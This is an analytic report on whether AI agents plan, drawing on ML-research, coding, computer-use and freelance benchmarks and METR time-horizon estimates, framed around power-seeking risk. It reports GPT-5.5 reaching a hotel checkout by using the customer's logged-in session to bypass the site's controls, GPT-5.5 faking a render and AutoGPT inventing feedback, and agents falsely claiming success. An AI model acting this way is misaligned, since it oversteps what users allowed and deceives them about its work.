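Claude Opus 5.5 had the best multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of the hours spent, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. So the recent acceleration has been in reaching good results with less experimenting, which better foresight would produce.

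Better knowledge of the literature would also produce this. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. Most of the stronger ones combined published techniques, a few modified one, and none contained a really new component. However, the human experts' solutions looked much the same (72% combined known techniques), and nobody would conclude that the experts weren't planning. Picking two known techniques that will work together on a new problem requires some prediction of their effects.

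A further experiment tested prediction directly. The models saw descriptions of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, along with the scores that preceded each one, and had to predict its score. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from always guessing that the score would not change and the minimum that random variation allows. These models evidently have a somewhat accurate world model of machine-learning experiments. This goes beyond PlanBench, where models could apply rules supplied in the prompt.

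It is less clear whether the Researcher uses those predictions to make choices, because in this experiment the models only made forecasts. One other result suggests that it may. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and it became about 1.4 times as efficient. But the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The model also searched the literature more widely, which could explain any gain there was.

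The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An agent with this weakness can make a good prediction, misread the outcome and continue in the wrong direction.

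The tasks also suit the models because each task runs on a single chip and has a quick, reliable score, which research at a large company often lacks. Multipliers on individual tasks often differ by factors of ten or more, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure. Even so, these results are the best evidence so far that agents doing something close to real technical work choose their actions partly by what they expect to happen.

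### Could it all be trial and error?

A sceptic can accept most of these results and still deny that coding agents plan. On this view an agent writes a plausible edit, runs the tests, and writes another if they fail. If each attempt has a chance p of working, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt will succeed 92% of the time if it gets 50 attempts. Repeated attempts alone could therefore make an agent that guesses poorly look very capable.

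A random change to a large program would almost never repair it, so the serious version of the view is that training has given the agent good guessing habits and the tests filter out the wrong guesses. Such an agent selects changes by their actual results, whereas Carlsmith's condition requires selecting actions by their predicted results. The difference matters to the risk argument because a system that depends on retries would be much less dangerous where a first failure would alert people, as a clumsy attempt to gain power probably would.

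High scores on tasks with generous feedback don't show whether an agent plans or relies on trial and error. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks, but the agents started from working programs and had up to 12 hours to improve them, which left room for a lot of trial and error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes much of the growth in the length of tasks that agents finish to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, but an agent could adapt to mistakes either by planning or by persistent guessing.

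Success in few attempts would be better evidence of planning. On SWE-bench an agent submits one answer, but it may have tried twenty edits against the project's own tests first. The usual scores leave out how many edits it made before the right one. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 4.8 ran about three times as many training runs when it did its own coding as when it worked through the Coder within the same budget, but its efficiency was practically the same (0.80 against 0.84). If its success came from the sheer number of trials, tripling them should have helped.

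Removing feedback is another way to distinguish between the accounts. On four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and all the scores from the Researcher. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the human experts could see their scores. Taken at face value, the results mean that these agents depend heavily on feedback but can still accomplish something without it.

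How the models handled the missing scores is better evidence of whether they plan. In nearly every attempt, both built their own tests to replace the hidden ones. This might be habit, since machine learning courses teach it, but Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. To do that, it had to form a view of how somebody would judge its work and act on that view. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly.

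Unfamiliar code provides a third kind of evidence, since a stock of good guesses should help less there. OpenAI's private code and the secret tasks in *TasteVal* are both somewhat unfamiliar, and agents now do fairly well on both. However, both are full of standard tools and methods that the models have read about thousands of times, so neither is unfamiliar in the way that Mystery Blocksworld was to GPT-4.

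Trial and error probably explains a large share of everyday repairs, where tests are quick and easy to run and planning ahead would often be wasted effort. People program that way too. But trial and error doesn't explain well how the newest models choose experiments, where each mistake uses up part of a fixed budget and the models still need less of that budget than the experts did.

For ordinary bugs, a swap like the one suggested earlier for the online shop's pricing error could provide more evidence about whether an agent predicts what its edits will do. An experimenter could write a second version of Django's login function where the two lines belong at the very top, then compare the agent's first edit in each version, before any test has run. Only an agent that predicts the effect of its edit should reliably make that first edit in a different place in each version.

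## Can computer-use and browser agents carry out the plans they form?

A coding agent that decides to change a line of a program can do so directly, because its actions are text. An agent that works through a screen and decides to close a pop-up window has to find the button, click it and check that the window has closed. Screen work is therefore a harder test of the execution part of Carlsmith's condition than programming is, and until recently agents were very bad at it.

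These agents run in the same kind of loop as coding agents. At each step the scaffold gives the model a picture of the screen, a text description of what is on it, or both. The text description is often an accessibility tree, a list of buttons, links and text boxes originally designed for tools such as screen readers. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) numbers each item in the list, so a button might appear as "[1582] Add to Cart" and the model can reply "click [1582]". A model that has only the picture must give a position instead, such as 300 pixels across and 540 down. The model can also type, scroll, drag or press a combination of keys. The scaffold performs the action, takes a new picture and queries the model again, so the model sees nothing that happens between pictures.

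### Booking a hotel room

In one task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, a user going to Paris with her husband asks the agent to open the booking page for the hotel Le Meurice on a mock travel site and select the Deluxe Suite. She will enter the personal details herself. The obvious plan is to search for the hotel, open its page, choose the room and stop at the checkout.

One agent had to close a promotional pop-up that drifted around the search results page before it could click on the hotel. It located the Close button in the upper right and clicked there, but by then the pop-up had moved to the lower left. It took another screenshot, aimed at the new position and missed again. The agent had identified the right step but failed to carry it out because the pop-up moved between each screenshot and click.

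The same plan could fail in other ways. A stray click might open the wrong hotel, and the agent would then have to notice the mistake and go back. It also has to stop at the right point. If it stops on the hotel's page, it hasn't selected the room, and if it continues past the checkout, it does something the user wanted to do herself.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the checkout by a different route. After repeated trouble with the pop-up and unresponsive buttons, it typed code into the browser's address bar to read the site's program. It found the hidden requests that the site uses to open a hotel's page and the checkout, sent one itself, and finished on a checkout page whose address it had written by hand. It got full marks, but *OSWorld 2.0* treats the method as a safety problem because the agent used the customer's logged-in session to get around the site's controls. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus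 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs.

When the pop-up blocked one route, the agent found another to the same result. That comes close to passing the test for having an objective, which the thermostat failed. Training on outcomes could have given the agent a habit of looking for such shortcuts, but an agent that had only memorised how people book hotels would not have done this.

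### From 14% to 90%

Zhou and colleagues built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing a shop's web pages, and wrote 812 tasks. In one, the agent has to look up Pittsburgh's art museums, work out an efficient route between them on a map, and write the route into a file in a code project. A program checks the contents of the file, so the agent can pass by any steps that produce the correct file. People completed 78% of the tasks, while the best GPT-4 agent completed 14%.

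*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of test to a whole desktop, with 369 tasks involving spreadsheets, email, image editing and other ordinary software. The best model completed 12% of the tasks. Computer science students who had not used the programs before completed 72%, typically in about two minutes each.

By 2025, OpenAI had an agent that worked from pixels alone and completed 58% of WebArena. It also scored 87% on WebVoyager, a popular test that uses live websites. Older tests often relied on saved copies of web pages, which go out of date. But WebVoyager's tasks were easy and its marking was lenient, so the 87% overstated the agent's ability. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, wrote a crude agent that only typed a query into Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks. The test's automatic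 judge also tended to mark tasks as complete when agents wrongly reported success.

Xue and colleagues replaced the earlier benchmark with Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people judge the results. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, completed 61% of the tasks, and an agent based on Claude 3.7 completed 56%. The other four agents each completed about 30%, including SeeAct, which dated from early 2024. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, running SeeAct on GPT-5 later raised its score to 42.3%, so a better model helped but doesn't seem to have been enough to match Operator.

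Scores have since risen a lot. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces official results on a corrected version of OSWorld. Its top score in August was 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without the element list or a separate channel for running code. *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, by the company Browser Use, reports that the same model completed 80% of 100 tasks on live websites, at a cost of $581.

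Agents are worse at clicking through graphical interfaces than these scores suggest. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks can be done entirely by typing commands in a terminal, and that in roughly another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with short programs. Most tasks take fewer than ten steps. About 10% had serious errors, such as a wrong answer in the grading program, and a similar share depend on live websites that may change. OSWorld's developers also keep correcting the tasks, which makes it hard to compare scores from 2024 and 2026 with each other or with the students' 72%.

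Vague instructions also cause failures. One task asks the agent to align a text box to the right, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this clearly meant the text inside the box rather than the box itself. An agent that guesses wrong can fail even if it makes no mistakes in planning or clicking.

### Was the plan wrong, or the click?

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. The agent often wrote out correct and detailed steps, then clicked in the wrong place. They describe this as "strong planning but weak execution". A misclick tended to lead to further errors, because the agent would try again and miss, or would open an unrelated program and fail to get back.

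If clicking was the main obstacle, telling the agent where everything is should remove most of the failures. Xie and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this test. They ran several models with the screenshot alone, then with the screenshot and an accessibility tree that gave the position and size of each element. These are the percentages of tasks the models completed:

| | Screenshot alone | With element positions |
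|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 5.8 | 3.5 |

The positions more than doubled the scores of the two OpenAI models, but GPT-4V still failed 88% of the tasks. In another set-up, the scaffold drew numbered boxes on the screenshot and the model only had to name a number, so it couldn't miss its target by a few pixels. GPT-4V scored 11.8%.

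So misclicks appeared in most failures but were probably seldom the only problem. Taken literally, the table implies that knowing the positions let GPT-4V complete about 7 of every 95 tasks it would otherwise have failed. That is probably an underestimate, because the lists were long and full of irrelevant items and seem to have made the Gemini models worse, but it is still far below 75%.

Gaps in the agent's world model explain some of the remaining failures. One task was to reduce the brightness of a picture in GIMP, an image editor. The agent didn't know which menu to open and tried menus at random until it ran out of steps. Xie and colleagues didn't test the agent with a correct plan that it only had to carry out, so their results don't show what share of failures bad plans caused.

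One of their experiments casts doubt on the "strong planning" half of their description. They took 28 tasks that an agent did fairly well on, completing about half, and moved the window, shrank it or cluttered the screen with other programs. Success fell by roughly 60% to 80%. The agent could sometimes switch to the right window, but it failed to enlarge it and got stuck. Someone with a plan for editing a document would enlarge the window and carry on, so the agent was probably relying heavily on the screen looking the way it expected.

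By 2025 the best web agent, Operator, was making a different kind of mistake. Xue and colleagues found that 57.7% of its failures involved filters or sorting, such as ignoring a price limit or setting the wrong date range, and 19.6% involved taking a wrong path through the site. Some of the filter errors may still have been misclicks. But Operator often rechecked the user's requirements and corrected its own filters, which makes it more likely that the remaining errors came from misreading or forgetting a requirement.

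### Losing track of the task

*OSWorld 2.0* contains 108 tasks that would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. When it came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them but earned 54.8% of the available marks for partial progress. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), a page that collects published scores, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% by September.

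*OSWorld 2.0* found that agents forgot conditions they had read earlier, missed information that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and handed in work without checking it. These failures had become a bigger problem than basic clicking and coding, except in special cases such as the moving pop-up.

In one task, the agent acts as an accountant who fills in a purchase-order spreadsheet according to rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent works, the manager sends more messages. One allows a camera that the rules had excluded, and another raises the limit on hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice the messages, work out which earlier entries are now wrong, and correct them. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in good order but missed one of the approvals. GPT-5.5 edited the file's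 underlying code and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. Once an early decision had become part of the plan, the models often failed to make all the changes that a late correction required.

Each model that the developers analysed spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them, even though these agents failed most of the tasks.

They sometimes did much better. In a visa task, one agent completed nine questionnaires but stopped before the final signature because the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 and the programme required $18,000. The site had warned that it would reject applications with insufficient funds. The agent explained the problem and asked for a new certificate. When one arrived, the agent noticed that the account number and deposit date matched the old one, and asked about that too. Weaker agents submitted the application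 despite the shortfall. The agent that stopped chose its action based on the rejection it predicted, and it did so hundreds of steps into the task.

### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* tests whether agents can produce work that somebody would pay for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 3D models, animations, floor plans, games and other past work from freelancers, along with the original instructions and files. The 240 projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

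In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues recorded what was wrong with the agents' work, often finding more than one fault in the same project:

| Fault | Share of the agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Poor quality is weak evidence about planning, since a person can plan a drawing carefully and draw it badly. Some other faults are stronger evidence. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and in another project a house looked different from one view to the next. Anyone who compared the results with the instructions would have noticed these faults. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents being unable to check and fix their work, especially when checking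 meant looking around a 3D model or playing a game.

GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of projects in a command-line scaffold and 0.8% in a scaffold where it operated a screen. These were only four and two projects, too few to prove much, but the difference fits the other evidence that operating a screen hindered agents.

In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The agents now had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. The Center also added a critic because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. This second agent opened the files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent the work back. The Center still considered operating professional software one of the things agents did worst.

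One of the failures came from faking a result rather than from clumsiness. A client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the model. AutoGPT did something similar when it invented user feedback, although GPT-5.5 had to do some work to produce its fake.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on a measure of accepted freelance work in November 2026, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Computer use improved much less, from 83.5% for Fable 5.1 to 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on part of OSWorld 2.1, which gives credit for partial progress. Better computer use therefore probably explains little of the gain in freelance work, and better design skills or more careful checking could explain more of it.

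### Planning with an unsteady hand

Carlsmith's definition requires a system to make plans and execute them. It isn't obvious whether an agent qualifies if it works out the right steps but keeps missing the button it tries to click.

The argument that an agent can misclick and still count as a planner starts with a person who has a severe tremor. She works out which train to catch to visit her sister, but keeps tapping the wrong date when she tries to buy a ticket on her phone. She can still plan, because she chose each step for what it would lead to and only the last movement went wrong. Larger buttons would let her buy the ticket without changing how she makes decisions. Similarly, it would be strange if a better pointing tool turned an agent into a planner. Carlsmith's predictive standard also supports this reading, because someone who assumes that the agent is planning will correctly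 predict where it tries to click.

The case against counting it is that the definition includes execution because the risk argument is about what systems do. A system that fails 95% of two-minute tasks, as GPT-4V did with screenshots alone, will not gain much power by using a computer. There is also less evidence that the agent was planning. We know that the woman with the tremor has a plan because, after a mistake, she sees the wrong date, goes back, and perhaps rings the station instead. Many 2024 agents clicked on the same wrong spot until they ran out of steps. The evidence that they had plans was mostly the text they wrote, which a plan generator can also write.

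The comparison seems right for an agent that misses, notices and tries something else, as in the hotel booking, where the agent saw that the pop-up was still open and aimed again at its new position. It does not fit the purchase orders, where agents never read the manager's new message or submitted a form without looking at it. These failures are evidence against an agent's ability to plan, because an agent that doesn't check what its last action did has a poor basis for predicting what the next one will do. As agents have become better at clicking, a larger share of their remaining failures has been of this kind, so today's failures are better evidence about planning than those of 2024, even though there are fewer of them.

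Being bad at clicking would also do little to limit a system that planned well, because it could use code to do much of what people do on a screen. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to programs. It reached the hotel's checkout by sending the site a request instead of clicking through its pages.

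## Does the length of tasks an agent can finish measure its planning?

Each test of coding or computer use gives a percentage, and 80% on one can mean something quite different from 80% on another. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* proposed using the time a skilled person would need to do a task as a common unit. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4's horizon was a few minutes, and the best agents now have horizons of about a working week. A person who spends a week on one job usually has to plan it, which might suggest that the time horizon also measures how far ahead an agent can plan.

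### How METR works out a horizon

METR first times people on each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people complete in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task.

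The agent then attempts each task six times, within time and token limits. A program scores the results, and reviewers check any runs that look like cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the formula, which one can rearrange to show the horizon directly:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

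Here t is the time a task takes people, p is the agent's chance of completing it, and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how much the agent's odds fall each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.7. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.7 gives about 2, so the agent's 80% horizon is four hours halved twice, or about one hour. On the same curve, the agent completes 67% of two-hour tasks, 33% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

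The four hours in this example are human working time. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so this agent might finish a four-hour task in well under an hour. Running all night doesn't show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon, since a person may be able to do the same work in ten minutes.

An agent with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length tends to succeed consistently at some of them and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, every run had the same result, whereas the usual curve predicts about 60% if the runs are independent. So whether an agent can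 do a task depends heavily on something about the task besides its length. That could be a need for foresight, but it could also be an unfamiliar programming tool or a confusing instruction.

### From minutes to a working week

METR's first results showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks, which grew from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the length of the others.

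The table shows how far horizons have risen. The first five rows are METR's January estimates. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and METR added the last model in May.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
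| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The intervals at the bottom of the table are very wide because few tasks were still hard enough to tell the best models apart. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

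The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. When METR changed the tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131. For models since 2024, it is 89 days on the revised tasks.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between METR's earlier figures for the periods since 2023 and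 since 2024, so growth has continued at about the pace METR had already measured.

Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of these evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were clearly below it. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

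Nobody can quickly check whether an answer to these tasks is right, which also makes it hard to train models on them by rewarding results. The models' weakness seems more likely to come from poor judgement than from poor planning, because they fell short both at designing evaluations and at scoring other people's arguments. Designing an evaluation takes some foresight, since the designer has to anticipate how a model will try to pass it, but scoring an argument takes almost none. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

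### How reliable are the numbers?

In METR's formula, each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is not much harder for an agent than one that takes three.

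Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction mostly affects older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they point out that the same relationship may not hold for tasks longer than the current ones, which go up to about 30 hours. There could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks that take people weeks.

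Outside software, the time people take on a task can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR, which applied its method to questions about videos and found little correlation between how long people took and how well models did. Another group found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

The human times are also uncertain. METR typically has about four attempts at a task, and for 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from each other, every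 horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed when it estimates how long the task takes. Many of them would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so the estimates are too short. Counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR suspects that another error makes the estimates too long, because the people it hires have never seen the project before and someone who worked on it every day would be faster.

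The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then seem shorter than they are, and recent models would have been underrated the most because their horizons depend on the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this. Otherwise, the growth in horizons looks solid, though the exact horizon of any one model looks uncertain.

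### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about agents inside the two companies, using the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, he estimates that METR's method would give a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. His estimates put the internal horizons at only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

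OpenAI's published success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks provide a rough check on Naam's estimate of 12 minutes for OpenAI. METR's curve, drawn through the October rates (46% and 35%) at the middle of each range, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The calculation is crude because it uses only two points, both far from 80%, but the result is close enough to suggest that Naam's estimate is about right.

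The same curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, which makes the agents look much more capable. The trend also depends on the choice of horizon. OpenAI's rates for March imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. Between March and October, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam is right that the 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than the forecasts he criticises. But the 50% horizon inside OpenAI doubled about every five months, which isn't dramatically slower than METR's 3.6 months. Some of that growth may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

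In an addendum, Naam takes up three objections. The first is that he may have used the wrong measure of ability. He inferred his figure of 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, rather than taking it from a METR measurement. The ratio of 133 is therefore only as reliable as that inference. But a large gap would remain without it. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the slope in the earlier example applies, its 80% horizon is about 10 hours, around 50 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

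Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could help explain why Naam gets a larger ratio for the best model available than for the companies' own models. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because each of those compares models from a single company.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Some requests at a real company can't succeed, because the idea doesn't work or the agent lacks access to something it needs. METR removes such tasks when it finds them. Suppose 15% of an agent's tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To complete 80% of all its tasks, the agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones. With a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7 on the possible tasks, its 80% horizon drops from one hour to about 15 minutes. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon, even if it completed every possible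 task.

Impossible tasks would also explain why the 80% horizon inside OpenAI hardly changed while the 50% horizon more than doubled. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, and vague or badly described tasks would have a similar effect. Because of these possibilities, a very short 80% horizon is poor evidence that agents can't plan for more than a few minutes.

Agents almost certainly do worse on real work than on benchmark tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on work from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

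Agents can also do much better than their horizons suggest. In early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra pointed to agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. These projects had very clear specifications. Agents of roughly the same period could fail at a two-hour job inside a company yet make good progress on a two-month project, which suggests that clear goals and good feedback affect success at least as much as length does.

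### What makes a long task long?

METR doesn't count solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one. This rules out one obvious way for a task to be long without requiring a plan. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

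That example requires memory and persistence, but it doesn't clearly require foresight, because the person debugging can deal with each problem when it appears without thinking about the next one.

Suppose a job involves ten decisions, each with three options that look equally sensible but only one that works. If an agent with no foresight finds out immediately whether each choice was correct, it needs two tries per decision on average, or about 20 in all. If it finds out only at the end whether the whole combination works, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations to search, which would take about 29,500 attempts on average. An agent that can predict what each option will lead to could finish either job on its first attempt. Both jobs might take a skilled person eight hours, in which case they would count equally toward a time horizon.

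The time a person takes on a task also includes a lot that isn't planning. METR says agents are faster than people largely because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and looking fewer things up. A person may spend two hours of a three-hour task reading about an unfamiliar tool. A model that learned about the tool in training can skip that reading, and a new model that knows about more tools will have a longer horizon even if it plans no further ahead than the old one.

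Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives each AI model an ability score based on which tasks it completes. Once rescaled, these scores are almost identical to METR's horizons, so the horizon seems to be close to a measure of general ability at these software tasks, expressed in hours. That ability presumably includes knowledge, accuracy, recovery from mistakes and perhaps planning, but a single number can't show how much each contributes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, similarly treats the curve as a convenient summary of success against difficulty, not as a description of how a model's reasoning fails.

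A long horizon is much better evidence about execution, which is one of the four parts of Carlsmith's condition and the one AutoGPT most obviously failed. An agent can't finish a day's work half the time if it regularly forgets what it is doing or repeats a failed command until its budget runs out. It has to stay on task for a long time and get past most obstacles, so a long horizon is real progress on this part of the condition.

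The length of tasks an agent can finish is weaker evidence that it has a good world model. Richens and colleagues linked longer goals to more accurate world models, but they measured length in steps, whereas METR measures it in hours of human work on a selected set of software tasks. The theorem by Richens and colleagues makes it plausible that agents with long horizons have learned a good deal about how software behaves, but we can't use it to infer how accurate an agent's world model is from its horizon in hours.

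Success on long tasks is some evidence that an agent selects actions by their predicted outcomes, because early mistakes in a long task can take a long time to fix. An agent that notices a mistake after five minutes loses only five minutes. If it chooses a way of storing data on Monday and discovers on Thursday that it won't work, it may have to redo most of the week's work. METR limits the time and tokens an agent can use, so one that finishes week-long tasks half the time under such a limit probably considers the later effects of its early steps when choosing them.

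But an agent could avoid bad early steps without predicting anything, by copying a design that has already worked for other people. A C compiler, for example, would take a person months to write, but most of the difficult early decisions have standard answers. Programmers have been writing compilers for decades, and textbooks describe how to divide one into parts. An agent can also check each part quickly by compiling small programs. On a project of the same length without a standard design, an agent would have to work out more for itself, so success would be better evidence of planning.

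### How to measure planning separately

A better test would keep human time roughly constant and vary how much foresight the tasks require. Researchers could vary:

- how many steps pass before the agent sees the effects of a choice;
- whether it can undo a mistake, and at what cost;
- whether the option that looks best at first leads to a dead end later;
- whether a standard solution exists that the agent may have memorised.

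In the job with ten decisions, for instance, an experimenter could keep the decisions the same but give all the feedback at the end instead of after each one. An agent that relied on trial and error would then do far worse, while the performance of one that predicted the outcomes would decline much less.

Some tests already vary one of these features. Shojaee and colleagues made their puzzles longer, but that also gave the models more moves to write out and more chances to make a mistake. Mystery Blocksworld makes a memorised solution harder to use, but its problems are tiny compared with a day's work. *TasteVal* comes closest because it hid the scores on four of its research tasks, which changed the feedback but not the work, although four tasks are too few to settle the matter.

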